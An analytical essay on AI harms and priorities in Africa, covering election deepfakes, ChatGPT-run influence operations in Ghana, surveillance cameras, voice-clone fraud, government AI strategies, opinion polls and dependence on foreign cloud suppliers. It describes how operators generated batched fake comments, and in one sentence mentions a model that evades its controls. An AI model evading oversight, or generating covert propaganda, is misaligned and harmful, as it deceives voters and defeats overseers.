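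A doctored video of Barack Obama endorsing Ruto also spread widely, and The Star's *Kenya Elections 2022* (2022) explained it, again without mentioning AI. Odanga Madung, a Mozilla Foundation fellow, blamed the platforms. He found that Facebook, TikTok and Twitter had broken their own election promises, according to Mozilla (2022).

None of this rules out deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person. Before the vote, Sunday Nation's *How deepfakes could make Kenyan politics murkier* reported that deepfake videos of both Ruto and Odinga had circulated, but it did not describe a specific one. There is solid evidence that Kenyans faced a great deal of paid deception in 2022, but very little evidence that AI produced it. That had changed by December 2025, when allAfrica published a fact-check of a video that combined real footage of the former president Uhuru Kenyatta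 with AI-generated audio to make him seem to call Ruto's election a mistake.

### Ghana's 2024 election

Investigators found that people had used AI in Ghana's election campaign. The civil society network Forus later called the election a "sobering case study" in how AI-driven disinformation intersects with electoral instability, but the original reports describe a much less effective use of AI than that suggests.

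OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts before the vote. It linked them to DigitSol, a firm with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The operators ran a website for a supposed youth initiative called Empowering Ghana and used ChatGPT to write articles praising the ruling party's candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia. They also generated comments in batches of 30, and a single account would post the whole batch under one of the group's own posts. Many of the Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, so OpenAI concluded that most had probably attracted no more than two real ones.

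The Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but more than half of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, so somebody had probably inflated the number. On X the group had 1,535 followers. OpenAI put the operation in the second of six impact categories, which covers campaigns that run on several platforms with no sign that real people spread them. OpenAI had some interest in reporting that its product did little damage, but the follower counts and comment patterns it published as evidence support its judgement.

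NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 171 accounts on X that posted in favour of Bawumia and against his opponent, John Mahama. Its report, Dimitris Dimitriadis's *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, said the accounts used ChatGPT. A detection tool rated it highly likely that ChatGPT had written their posts. The accounts tended to post at regular intervals during the Ghanaian working day, often ten or more times. But most of their likes and reposts came from each other, according to Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024). Dimitriadis told Rest of World that the accounts had added nothing new to the debate, because their hashtags and talking points were already popular. He said their impact was "inherently difficult" to assess.

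Fake recordings were potentially more dangerous. In *Countering electoral disinformation*, a review by the project Fact-Check Ghana, Asante (2025) recalled that about three supposedly secret recordings of the candidates appeared days before the vote. They suggested that Bawumia and Mahama had incited supporters to violence, and in one a fake Mahama plotted with an electoral officer to rig the result. The American fact-checker PolitiFact examined another clip, in which a voice passed off as Bawumia's called Ghanaians gullible. Asante mentions these alongside a much larger number of ordinary falsehoods, including stories about thugs hired from Burkina Faso. Both ChatGPT operations backed Bawumia, who lost to Mahama. Nobody has shown that they changed any votes, although his loss doesn't prove that they had no effect.

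### What AI adds to an election

Researchers in South Africa reached a similar conclusion about the country's 2024 election. In *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024) found few examples of AI-made disinformation and no sign of a significant effect. They credited a free press and suggested that voters had been expecting fakes. DFRLab also found that generative AI played only a limited role, in *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024).

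Most of that monitoring covered publicly visible material, and Van Damme and colleagues point out that 96 per cent of South Africans use WhatsApp, where messages are private. Gondwe studied 22,384 messages from 47 political WhatsApp groups during the same election and concluded that deepfakes, emotional manipulation and trust between group members had helped false stories to spread. Public monitoring may therefore have missed some of the problem. But one would expect to find such material in groups of politically active people, and its presence there is little evidence of how the wider public voted.

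The best evidence that a deepfake can change minds comes from Kenya. Wack and Prochaska (2026), in *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation*, showed 7,000 people there a generated clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme. Support for the politician fell when the comments under the clip didn't say it was fake, and sceptical comments restored part of that support. People also dismissed a deepfake more readily if it attacked a candidate they supported. The researchers made sure people saw the clip, but in an election someone would have to get it to voters.

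AI disinformation is harder to spread in countries where many people are offline. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. Radio is still the most widely used source of news. *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) cites a survey of 38 African countries in which 59 per cent of people heard news on the radio at least a few times a week. DW reported that the researchers Nehring and Allen had seen comparatively few deepfakes spreading in many African nations because fewer people there are online. Schroeder and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this. Journalists, teachers and religious leaders are often online, and a radio presenter who believes a fake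 can pass it on to listeners who will never see the correction.

Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous "swarms", large groups of AI agents that pose as people and adjust their messages as they go. They expect people working with AI to be the more immediate problem. They mention one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. However, readers may not have changed their minds any more often.

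*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller measurement. A detector run over 187,778 posts classified 5.9 per cent of election images as deepfakes, but the harmful ones drew only 0.1 per cent of views on X. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that deceptive use of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide fell short of researchers' expectations. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* says that no comprehensive data exist for 2025. The fakes in these elections were made with weaker tools than those now on sale. Before South Africa's 2026 municipal elections, the researcher Tom Gshlain warned that cheap tools let people deceive large numbers of voters with very accurate fakes (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*).

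Nigeria votes early in 2027. The electoral commission is investigating its preliminary voter register, which appears to contain AI-generated faces, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). The register also includes duplicate names and dead people, which can happen without AI. Lois Ugbede, an editor at the fact-checking platform DUBAWA, said parties were already exaggerating the size of their crowds in pictures.

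Akintunde Babatunde, who runs a journalism centre in Abuja, was more worried that people would stop believing genuine evidence. He cited a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a rally and then claimed the clips were manipulated. Bitange Ndemo, who chaired Kenya's government taskforce on AI, had predicted this before the 2022 election. AI causes this harm merely by being able to produce convincing fakes, so counting deepfakes does not measure it.

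### Cameras and the police

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. The figure dates from November 2020, when the government was cracking down after protests. The police counted arrests rather than convictions, and had an obvious interest in presenting the cameras as a success. Outsiders can't tell from the figure how many of the suspects were protesters, or how many the police would have found anyway through informants and ordinary footage.

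Facial recognition cameras are a danger to dissidents when they identify people accurately, but their mistakes put everyone else at risk too. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, a fellow computer scientist, tested commercial software in 2018 and found an error rate of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. Their research did much to make bias in AI a public issue. But the software they tested was guessing people's gender rather than matching them to a police list, and newer systems have replaced it, so the results don't show how often a camera in Kampala picks out the wrong person today.

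In Zimbabwe, activists fear that the authorities will use facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo to watch opponents. The fear is reasonable given how the state has treated its opponents, but it concerns future use. Segun and his co-authors also mention Nigeria's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts, which would have been censorship but did not require AI. The lack of evidence about surveillance is not very reassuring, because the police hold the records and have little reason to publish them.

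### Cloned voices and faces

Fraud ought to be easier to measure, since victims know how much money they lost. Segun and his co-authors, citing a study of Ghanaian fraud networks, report that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. The crime is plausible because a few seconds of recorded speech can be enough to copy a voice, and a mobile payment is hard to get back. But they don't say how many victims there were or how much they lost in total. They also report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That is roughly 15 for every person in the country, so most must have been automated probes, and the figure doesn't count voice cloning separately.

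African Arguments' *The Algorithm Will See You Now* describes a newer problem in Kenya, "deepfake doctors", which can harm people's health as well as their finances. The signs that used to give away a fake video, such as a badly drawn hand, are disappearing. Kenya's data protection and cybercrime laws cover some of the risk. Lawmakers are also considering an Artificial Intelligence Bill, which critics say relies too much on harsh penalties.

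A bank or mobile money company could find out what AI adds to fraud by comparing losses from cloned voices with losses from the older scam in which a text message claims to be from a relative with a new number. The companies have the complaint records needed for this, so regulators in Ghana and Kenya could measure this present harm quite soon.

### Armed drones

Drones have killed many civilians in Africa. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone struck a religious celebration in the village of Tudun Biri, in Kaduna State, and killed at least 85 people. The army admitted it had misread the crowd's movements as those of armed bandits. In September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher, in Sudan, during prayers and killed more than 70.

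Neither case is evidence of harm by AI. People chose the wrong target in Tudun Biri, and nobody has shown that software picked the mosque in El Fasher. A remotely piloted drone can be as deadly as an autonomous one. Segun and his co-authors write about autonomous drones in counter-terrorism and about private military contractors using AI without oversight, but they document no death in Africa that resulted from a decision made by AI. AI could make such mistakes rarer by reading images better, or more common by letting a tired officer approve more strikes in an hour. Investigators would need the targeting records to tell which, and armies seldom release them.

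The clearest link between AI and killing in Africa may be a much older kind of system than generative AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* states that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war, but the headline of the BBC article it cites is about Facebook's algorithms having "supercharged" hate speech. Those algorithms are also AI, but they choose which posts people see, and people wrote the hate speech. This fits Orembo's idea of deployment risk very well, because an ordinary system built to hold people's attention became dangerous in a country at war.

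### Whether the two concerns compete

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from immediate harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Kenyans or Nigerians might react differently. We can also infer little about budgets from the result, because people can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

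Institutions have to choose which harms to work on. Orembo points out that AI safety institutes concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy, and a specialist who spends the year on those is not testing welfare software. Segun and his co-authors fear that powerful states' interest in the technical side of safety will lead them to overlook social and economic damage. However, one co-author is Cecil Abungu, the leading African advocate of taking catastrophic risk seriously. The paper treats loss of control, election fakes and violence against women online as parts of one agenda, so people who prioritize current harms and people who prioritize catastrophic risks can work together, at least in principle.

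Money is harder to move from preventing extinction to addressing present harms than the critics suggest. A donor who gives to prevent extinction would probably not pay for a welfare appeals office in Lusaka if the extinction projects closed. But African governments have small budgets to allocate, and the case for spending them on present harms first is strong even for someone who accepts the warnings. If models go wrong in much the same way everywhere, as Ireri and colleagues concluded, a Kenyan regulator can learn a good deal from a British test of whether a model helps with pathogens, but no British institute will check whether a lender in Nairobi turns away market traders. To use the British tests, the regulator would rely on foreign institutes to share their results and on companies to keep giving those institutes access, which Orembo notes they do voluntarily.

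A few measures address both present harms and future risks. A rule that companies must report serious incidents would cover cloned-voice fraud as well as a model that evades its controls, and a country that learns to investigate drone strikes by remote pilots will be better prepared for strikes directed by software. But other measures serve only one purpose, such as appeals against loan refusals or tests of whether AI could help engineer diseases. A ministry with two AI specialists can't do everything, and it would make sense for both to work on loan refusals first.

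## The view that missing out on AI is the greater danger

Many African business leaders and ministers would rather have those two specialists get AI into clinics, schools and farms quickly. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed this view in early 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a July 2026 study by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan of how African governments talk about AI, opens with that line. Someone who agrees with Abiy can accept that AI does harm and still think a poor country loses more by staying as it is.

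### Why waiting has a cost

The argument starts from present hardship in Africa. Afrobarometer, a survey network, interviewed adults face to face in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. Over the previous year, 65 per cent had gone short of medical care, 58 per cent of food and 57 per cent of clean water, according to its report *Most Africans continue to experience economic hardship despite signs of recovery*. The network's longer report in French, *La plupart des Africains restent confrontés à des difficultés économiques* (2026), cites a United Nations estimate that more than 145 million Africans have jobs but live in extreme poverty.

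Shortages like these already cause deaths that have nothing to do with AI. If a tool would let a nurse catch illnesses she now misses, patients it could have saved die each year that a health ministry spends deciding whether to approve it. Officials easily overlook those deaths, because the public blames a ministry for approving a bad tool but rarely notices who died while it was deciding.

This is a good argument for adopting tools that work. Trials are still under way in clinics, schools and small firms to find out which ones do, and a tool that gives bad advice can kill people too. A country that waits to buy can also learn from other people's mistakes and will often pay less.

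The argument only partly conflicts with the extinction warnings. Jacob Coxon wanted companies and governments to stop the race towards AI that surpasses humans. A clinic in Togo could keep using today's models during such a pause. It would miss any benefits of better models, which could be large for patients whose languages today's models handle badly.

National rules cause sharper disagreement. At the United Nations town hall where Nigeria's technology minister defended his fibre-optic project, Nthanda Maduwi, founder of the Ntha Foundation, said nobody should rush "to regulate what we have not created or do not understand". She feared that officials would write rules to win money from donors. Morocco's minister for digital transition, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, replied that countries need regulation precisely because the tools come from outside. Seghrouchni had the better argument, since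 most countries regulate medicines they don't make. But Maduwi's fear is reasonable in places where foreign funders pay for much of the policy work.

### Skipping stages, as with mobile phones

People who want fast adoption of AI usually point to mobile phones. Most African countries never finished building landline networks. Masts could reach a village more cheaply than copper wire, so people went straight to mobile phones, and many later used them to send money without opening a bank account. Development experts call this leapfrogging.

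Sub-Saharan Africa has more than 1.1 billion mobile money accounts, the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu writes in *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa’s Bright AI Future*, a November 2025 article on the website of his company, Heirs Holdings. That is almost one account per person, so many people must have several. He adds that the region handled $1.1 trillion in mobile money payments in 2024, nearly 65 per cent of the world total by value. The region has 16 per cent of the world's population but leads the world in mobile money. Elumelu told an audience that Africans could do the same with AI, "but we must act now", Business Today NG's *Tony Elumelu Pushes For Global Investment In AI* reported.

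Elumelu's urgency comes from his belief that the older routes out of poverty are closing. Some countries grew by running call centres and many by building factories, and he thinks AI and robots will leave both with far fewer workers. If he is right, a country can't wait and industrialise later in the usual way. The African Union's AI strategy similarly presents AI as a way around traditional industrialisation, according to Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026). They object that this picture leaves out debt, reliance on other people's infrastructure, and who owns the technology.

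The comparison with phones has other weaknesses. A mobile phone fully replaced a landline, whereas AI replaces only part of a health service. A chatbot that correctly suspects pneumonia is little use if the clinic has no antibiotics. Phones also work equally well in every language, but a student in Zimbabwe complained to researchers that AI tools learn the world's major languages, "unlike Shona", which about 14 million people speak. So leapfrogging is most plausible where people mainly lack information, as when a farmer needs to identify a crop disease and can buy the treatment locally.

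AI has an advantage over earlier technologies because people can use it on phones they already own. This makes adoption cheap in a country where most people are online. But if most people are offline, AI may first help those who are already doing best.

### Electricity, compute and the people who sell them

Elumelu also made the best-known objection to this enthusiasm. He said in London in November 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack ordinary electricity, in remarks his foundation published as *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR’s Full Remarks on CNN’s Global Perspective*. Iluobe and Selvan quote him as a sceptic, but in the article he published that month he wrote that his bank, United Bank for Africa, was using AI in everything it did. He seems to mean that investment should go to electricity first.

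Elumelu has strong grounds for that. About 600 million Africans have no electricity. Nigeria generates around 5,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people, about 25 watts each, enough for two or three LED bulbs. Private generators add to this but are expensive. His foundation has funded more than 24,000 young entrepreneurs, and he reports that unreliable power constantly holds them back.

But his own example of mobile money counts against putting electricity strictly before AI. Mobile money spread across the region while hundreds of millions of people had no power at home, because they could charge a phone at a shop or a neighbour's house. The computers that run an AI model can be in another country, so a farmer with a charged phone and a signal can use AI before the grid reaches the village. A factory or a hospital still needs steady power, whatever software it runs.

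Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Econet and Cassava Technologies, is more worried about a shortage of compute and skills. *Africa's First AI Factory Is Here*, published in Sarah's Newsletter, quotes him as saying that without direct access to compute, Africans will be "left out in the cold". He told the Southern African Times that without investment in science and mathematics teaching, "we will continue to be consumers rather than innovators".

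Both men sell what they think Africa lacks. Masiyiwa announced on LinkedIn that his company would let anyone "simply rent compute time", Bulawayo24 reported, and Elumelu's companies generate and distribute power. Either may still be right, since investors put money into what they believe is scarce. But a government deciding what to build first should get its estimates of what is lacking from someone else.

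Masiyiwa's statements also don't distinguish between a country missing out on using AI and missing out on making it. The poverty argument is about using AI, because a sick child gains as much from a good tool made in California as from one made in Johannesburg. The case for making AI in Africa is a separate argument about wages, profits and control.

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, told an African Union meeting in 2025 that his country had chosen not to remain among the "passive consumers of imported innovation", according to an African Union press release. In February 2026 he told African leaders that Ethiopia had founded the continent's first AI institute in 2020 and would open an AI university, according to *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* (2026) by the state news agency, ENA. In October he invited Russian universities to help with teaching and research there, and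 said African institutions should decide how AI tools use their data, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

The World Bank advised Ethiopia to adopt and adapt existing AI before trying to compete at the frontier, because the country has weak digital infrastructure and too few skilled people (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI*). Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said countries should start even earlier, by identifying their main problems before choosing technology, infrastructure and data (Global Issues, 2026, *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert*). If the problem is a shortage of antibiotics, for example, the answer may not involve AI.

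### How governments talk about AI

Iluobe and Selvan examined whether African governments pay as much attention to AI's dangers as to its promise. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by the African Union and ten states: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia. They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from the African Union and thirteen countries, which were the same states except Uganda, plus Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania. They give the number of countries as twelve in their introduction, but they list and rate thirteen.

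They read each document in full and coded it by hand. They judged each strategy's tone, how strongly it presented AI as a driver of development, how prominent safety was, and how much detail it gave on carrying out the policy. They sorted each government's speeches into one of three types. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine large ambitions with serious discussion of risk.

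Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into two kinds. Proximate safety covers near-term risks from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, many of which a government can deal with through its own laws. Structural safety covers slower and larger dangers that no parliament can handle alone, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Iluobe and Selvan don't rank one kind above the other, and the two are connected, since widespread disinformation makes it harder for voters to hold anyone to account.

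All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development, but their emphasis on safety varied much more. Six of the thirteen countries' strategies got a low rating for safety, and where safety appeared, it was nearly always proximate. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's covers lost jobs, "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about structural safety in any of the strategies.

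That last finding depends partly on what the study counts as a structural risk. Data colonialism and platform power are about a few foreign companies having too much control, which fits the study's own definition, so Kenya deserves more credit than it receives in the study. The finding is also slightly out of date, because two months after the study, President Ramaphosa of South Africa told the BRICS summit that humans might struggle to control advanced AI.

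Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets of documents, so one can compare what their governments wrote with what they said:

| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Type of speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
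| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |

Ethiopia has the widest gap between its strategy and its leaders' speeches. The strategy treats AI as a tool that needs managing, but Iluobe and Selvan found the speeches enthusiastic, with little about risk. The occasion may explain most of this difference, because a leader at a summit is often trying to attract partners, while a strategy has room for a chapter on risk. Morocco was cautious in both, and it was the only government whose speeches did not put a high emphasis on development. Only South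 Africa scored higher on safety in its speeches than in its strategy.

The ratings are rough because thirty-five documents across eleven governments and organisations average about three each, so one unusual speech could change a country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan considered automated text analysis but decided that their documents were too few and too varied. They included only occasions where AI was the main subject. They warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver, and that the study measures how governments present AI, not what they do about it. They thank people at an effective altruism conference for ideas, so they may have been more inclined than most to conclude that safety was neglected.

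The two researchers left out some speeches and statements because of language and translation problems, and this could matter a good deal. Of the thirteen strategies, six came from governments that work mainly in French or Arabic, and all of those except Morocco's got a low safety rating. Of the other seven, only Zambia's did. The French- and Arabic-speaking governments may care less about safety, or the researchers may have missed more of what they said. A French-speaking colleague could check this in a few weeks.

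The study also doesn't compare African governments with others, so readers can't use its ratings to judge whether Ghana's ministers are keener on AI than Denmark's. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. They point out that most African states have no AI strategy, and they expect those governments to pay even less attention to safety than the ones they studied.

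### Safety as a luxury good

One explanation for the pattern is that safety is a luxury good, something people spend more on as they get richer. A government short of nurses and power stations puts off dealing with dangers that look distant or uncertain until it has met basic needs. On this account, the neglect is sensible, and outsiders who complain about it are asking poor countries to adopt rich countries' spending priorities.

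Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this and make two replies. The first is that many of the risks, including disinformation, misuse of surveillance and the loss of some jobs, are already here. The second is that countries are becoming more dependent on foreign technology, and governments will find it hard to change their infrastructure and standards once they have chosen them. Because these dangers are already growing, countries can't put off dealing with them.

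They also reply that governments' choices between safety and opportunity are skewed, because optimistic talk about AI plays down the obstacles and large technology companies influence which issues officials treat as important. Some of the neglect may therefore reflect lobbying more than a careful judgement about needs.

The first reply works better for some risks than for others. Their main election example is Kenya in 2022, where the evidence that AI had much effect is weak. Lock-in is a better example, because a ministry that signs a ten-year contract gives up choices whether or not it considered them. But the present harms they list are proximate, and the urgency of those harms doesn't establish that a government should spend money on the structural risks they think it neglects.

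A view that a minister adopted because of lobbying is not necessarily mistaken. A health minister who has heard too much from technology companies, for example, may still be right that a working clinic should come first.

The study's own ratings are a better argument against the luxury explanation than either reply. If safety were a luxury, richer countries should give it more attention. South Africa and Morocco fit this fairly well, but Egypt is much richer than Rwanda or Ethiopia, and its strategy got a low rating while theirs got medium-high. Writing about safety costs little, though, and the luxury explanation may be truer of spending on inspectors and laboratories, which the study didn't measure.

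Iluobe and Selvan also suggest a more political reason for ignoring structural risks. A deepfake has a victim, who is sometimes a politician, and officials can start with existing laws on fraud or privacy. Nobody can point to the victim of a gradual concentration of power, so a minister gets little credit for working on it.

### What people in African countries tell pollsters

Governments and investors often speak for Africans without asking them. The best recent survey is from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It interviewed national samples of adults face to face in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between January and April 2025, so people who are never online could take part. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life", how much they had heard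 about AI, and whom they trusted to regulate it effectively.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard nothing about AI | 49% | 32% | 34% |
| More excited than concerned | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| More concerned than excited | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 42% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 54% | 46% | 64% |
| Trust the United States to | 62% | 79% | 50% |
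| Trust China to | 61% | 79% | 57% |

In all three countries more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, though the difference was small in Nigeria. About half of Kenyans had never heard of AI, so some respondents were reacting to the interviewer's one-sentence description of it.

A survey by the polling company Ipsos for Google a few months later found much more enthusiasm. Ipsos (2026) questioned about 1,000 adults online in each of Nigeria and South Africa in September and October 2025. Asked whether they were more excited about AI's possibilities or more concerned about its risks, 80 per cent of the Nigerians and 65 per cent of the South Africans said they were wholly or mostly excited. Ipsos also found that 88 per cent of the Nigerians had used an AI tool in the past year, although Pew had recently found that a third of Nigerian adults had never heard of AI.

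Part of the difference comes from the wording. Pew let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, whereas Ipsos made them lean one way. That could account for the whole gap in South Africa, but not in Nigeria. Even if every Nigerian in Pew's middle group had leaned towards excitement, only 70 per cent of those who answered would have been excited. The rest of the gap must come from changes in opinion between the surveys or from the people Ipsos reached. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI, so an online sample will probably overstate excitement.

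Younger people have high hopes as well. The charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in eight African countries (Angola, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe) and in India and Nepal. The researchers report on the South African technology site Stuff that nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education and half expected better job or income prospects within five years. Only 14 per cent had earned anything directly from AI so far. In every African country except Nigeria, more than half said the high price of mobile data limited their use, and the researchers found that most regarded leapfrogging as just talk.

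Two-thirds of these young people used AI every day, so they aren't typical of their countries, and the sample averages fewer than 200 people per country. But their answers suggest how opinion could change as AI spreads. Those who used AI most were the most worried, especially about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have.

In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, by the research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). That figure combines all 15 countries, so it can't show what Nigerians think.

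None of these surveys asked people whether AI or missing out on it is the greater danger, so neither Abiy nor his critics can claim the public's support. Young people in the ten-country survey overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules. In Nigeria, however, fewer than half of adults trust the government to do this well.

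## The view that dependence on foreign AI companies is the main danger

People who fear dependence would say that Kenyans and Nigerians are wrong to trust the United States and China, because American and Chinese companies already own much of what African AI runs on. They make two arguments, one about who profits from AI and the other about who controls it.

### Profit and control

Birhane (2020) made the anti-colonial version of this case in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. European governments once took control of African countries by force, and Birhane argued that technology companies now gain similar control by owning the digital systems people rely on. In 2016, for instance, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, partly on humanitarian grounds. In Birhane's view, the company was treating Africans as free raw material and claiming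 the right to decide what counts as knowledge about them.

Birhane's other main example is digital lending. Branch and Tala, two of Kenya's leading loan apps, had their headquarters in California. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile company, made a $620 million profit in 2019 and paid it out to investors. Vodafone, a British company, held 40 per cent of the shares and the Kenyan government held 35 per cent.

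On those figures, Vodafone's share of the profit was about $250 million and the government's about $220 million. That money left Kenya does not mean that Kenyans lost by the arrangement. People use mobile money because it is useful to them, and Tony Elumelu counts the industry among Africa's great successes. Evidence of exploitation would have to include what borrowers paid and whether the loans left them poorer, and Birhane gives no figures on either.

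Others have extended the argument to minerals and labour. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance points out that Congolese children mine minerals for digital devices and that Kenyans moderate content and label data. It argues that Africans already take part in the AI industry, but mostly in tedious, badly paid and sometimes harmful jobs.

The sovereignty version is about authority over infrastructure, standards, rules and government purchasing. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke compared the two versions in their July essay for Africa Is a Country. The difference matters for policy. A Kenyan-owned lender that charged ruinous interest would satisfy someone who cared only about sovereignty, but not Birhane. A ministry that rented computing from Microsoft under a contract it could easily leave would keep control, even though the profit went abroad.

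Nyamnjoh and Timcke criticize both the anti-colonial version of this view and the case for sovereignty. The anti-colonial version can treat Africans as if they were all in the same position and had no choices of their own. It doesn't easily account for someone like Strive Masiyiwa, who sells computing to other Africans with American backing. Advocates of sovereignty sometimes confuse announcing control with having it, and assume that a government will use that control for the public's benefit.

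Someone can hold either version of this view without rejecting AI. Birhane, for example, objected to a business model but praised a Kenyan team's AI tool for spotting disease in cassava plants.

### What would happen if suppliers cut access

The danger differs a good deal between the layers of technology behind an AI service, starting with the chips. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the graphics processing units (GPUs) in the main African projects. If it stopped selling to them, the chips already in Cape Town would keep working, and users would feel the loss gradually as demand grew and parts wore out. Users would feel a price rise sooner because it would increase the rent they pay.

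Data centres are harder to take away. Nanyang Technological University (2025) put capacity at 408 megawatts in South Africa, 140 in Nigeria, 118 in Egypt, 79 in Kenya and 65 in Morocco, so South Africa had half of the five countries' total. The American company Digital Realty owns 55 per cent of Teraco, South Africa's dominant operator, according to Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories* (2026). Digital Realty also runs a new centre in Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026). A foreign owner can raise the rent but can't move the building, and a government could take it over in an emergency. These countries control electricity more directly than any other input, although many of them are short of it.

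Losing cloud services would do the most damage in the shortest time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing and storage in South Africa, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes Huawei and Alibaba as growing rivals on the continent. A hospital that keeps its records with one of these companies could lose access overnight, and moving to another supplier can take months because engineers must rework the software.

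A company can also scale back gradually. *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Microsoft told staff in Nairobi in October 2026 that it was closing its engineering operations there. The closure doesn't cut off anyone's cloud service, but Kenya had no say in it, or in the $329 million expansion in South Africa that Microsoft had announced six months earlier.

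African users get most of their advanced models from American and Chinese companies. If one company cut them off, they could often switch to another company's model within days, perhaps with worse results. A government order would be more serious, because it could cover every company in that country. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced models. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African, as Brookings notes in an analysis of open AI in Africa. The United States withdrew the rule that May, but it had shown how easily African countries could be left out of such exemptions.

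Africans supply foreign companies with data. Lending apps collect browsing histories, locations and spending records, and if a lender leaves the country, its borrowers could lose the records that prove they repay their debts. Governments often respond by requiring companies to store data locally, which makes the data easier for local courts to reach but doesn't stop a foreign owner from using it.

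A complete cut-off seems less likely than a price rise or a gradual withdrawal, because the companies want customers. Governments can also prepare for a cut-off cheaply by keeping copies of their records and practising moving them to another supplier. These steps protect a ministry much better than publishing a sovereignty strategy alone.

### Who can get a graphics processor

For most African developers, the problem is getting access to computing power at all. Brookings cites a survey, from about 2024, of data scientists on Zindi, a platform that runs AI competitions. Only 1 per cent had GPUs on site. Another 4 per cent rented them through the cloud, and most of these could afford no more than $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day on an A100, an old Nvidia chip. The other 95 per cent worked on standard laptops or used free online tools with tight limits.

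Renting chips has become somewhat cheaper since then. Daily Maverick reported that Nvidia chips rented for about $10 an hour in South Africa by February 2026. At that rate, $1,000 a month would buy a little over three hours a day, but $1,000 is more than 40% of Kenya's annual GDP per person.

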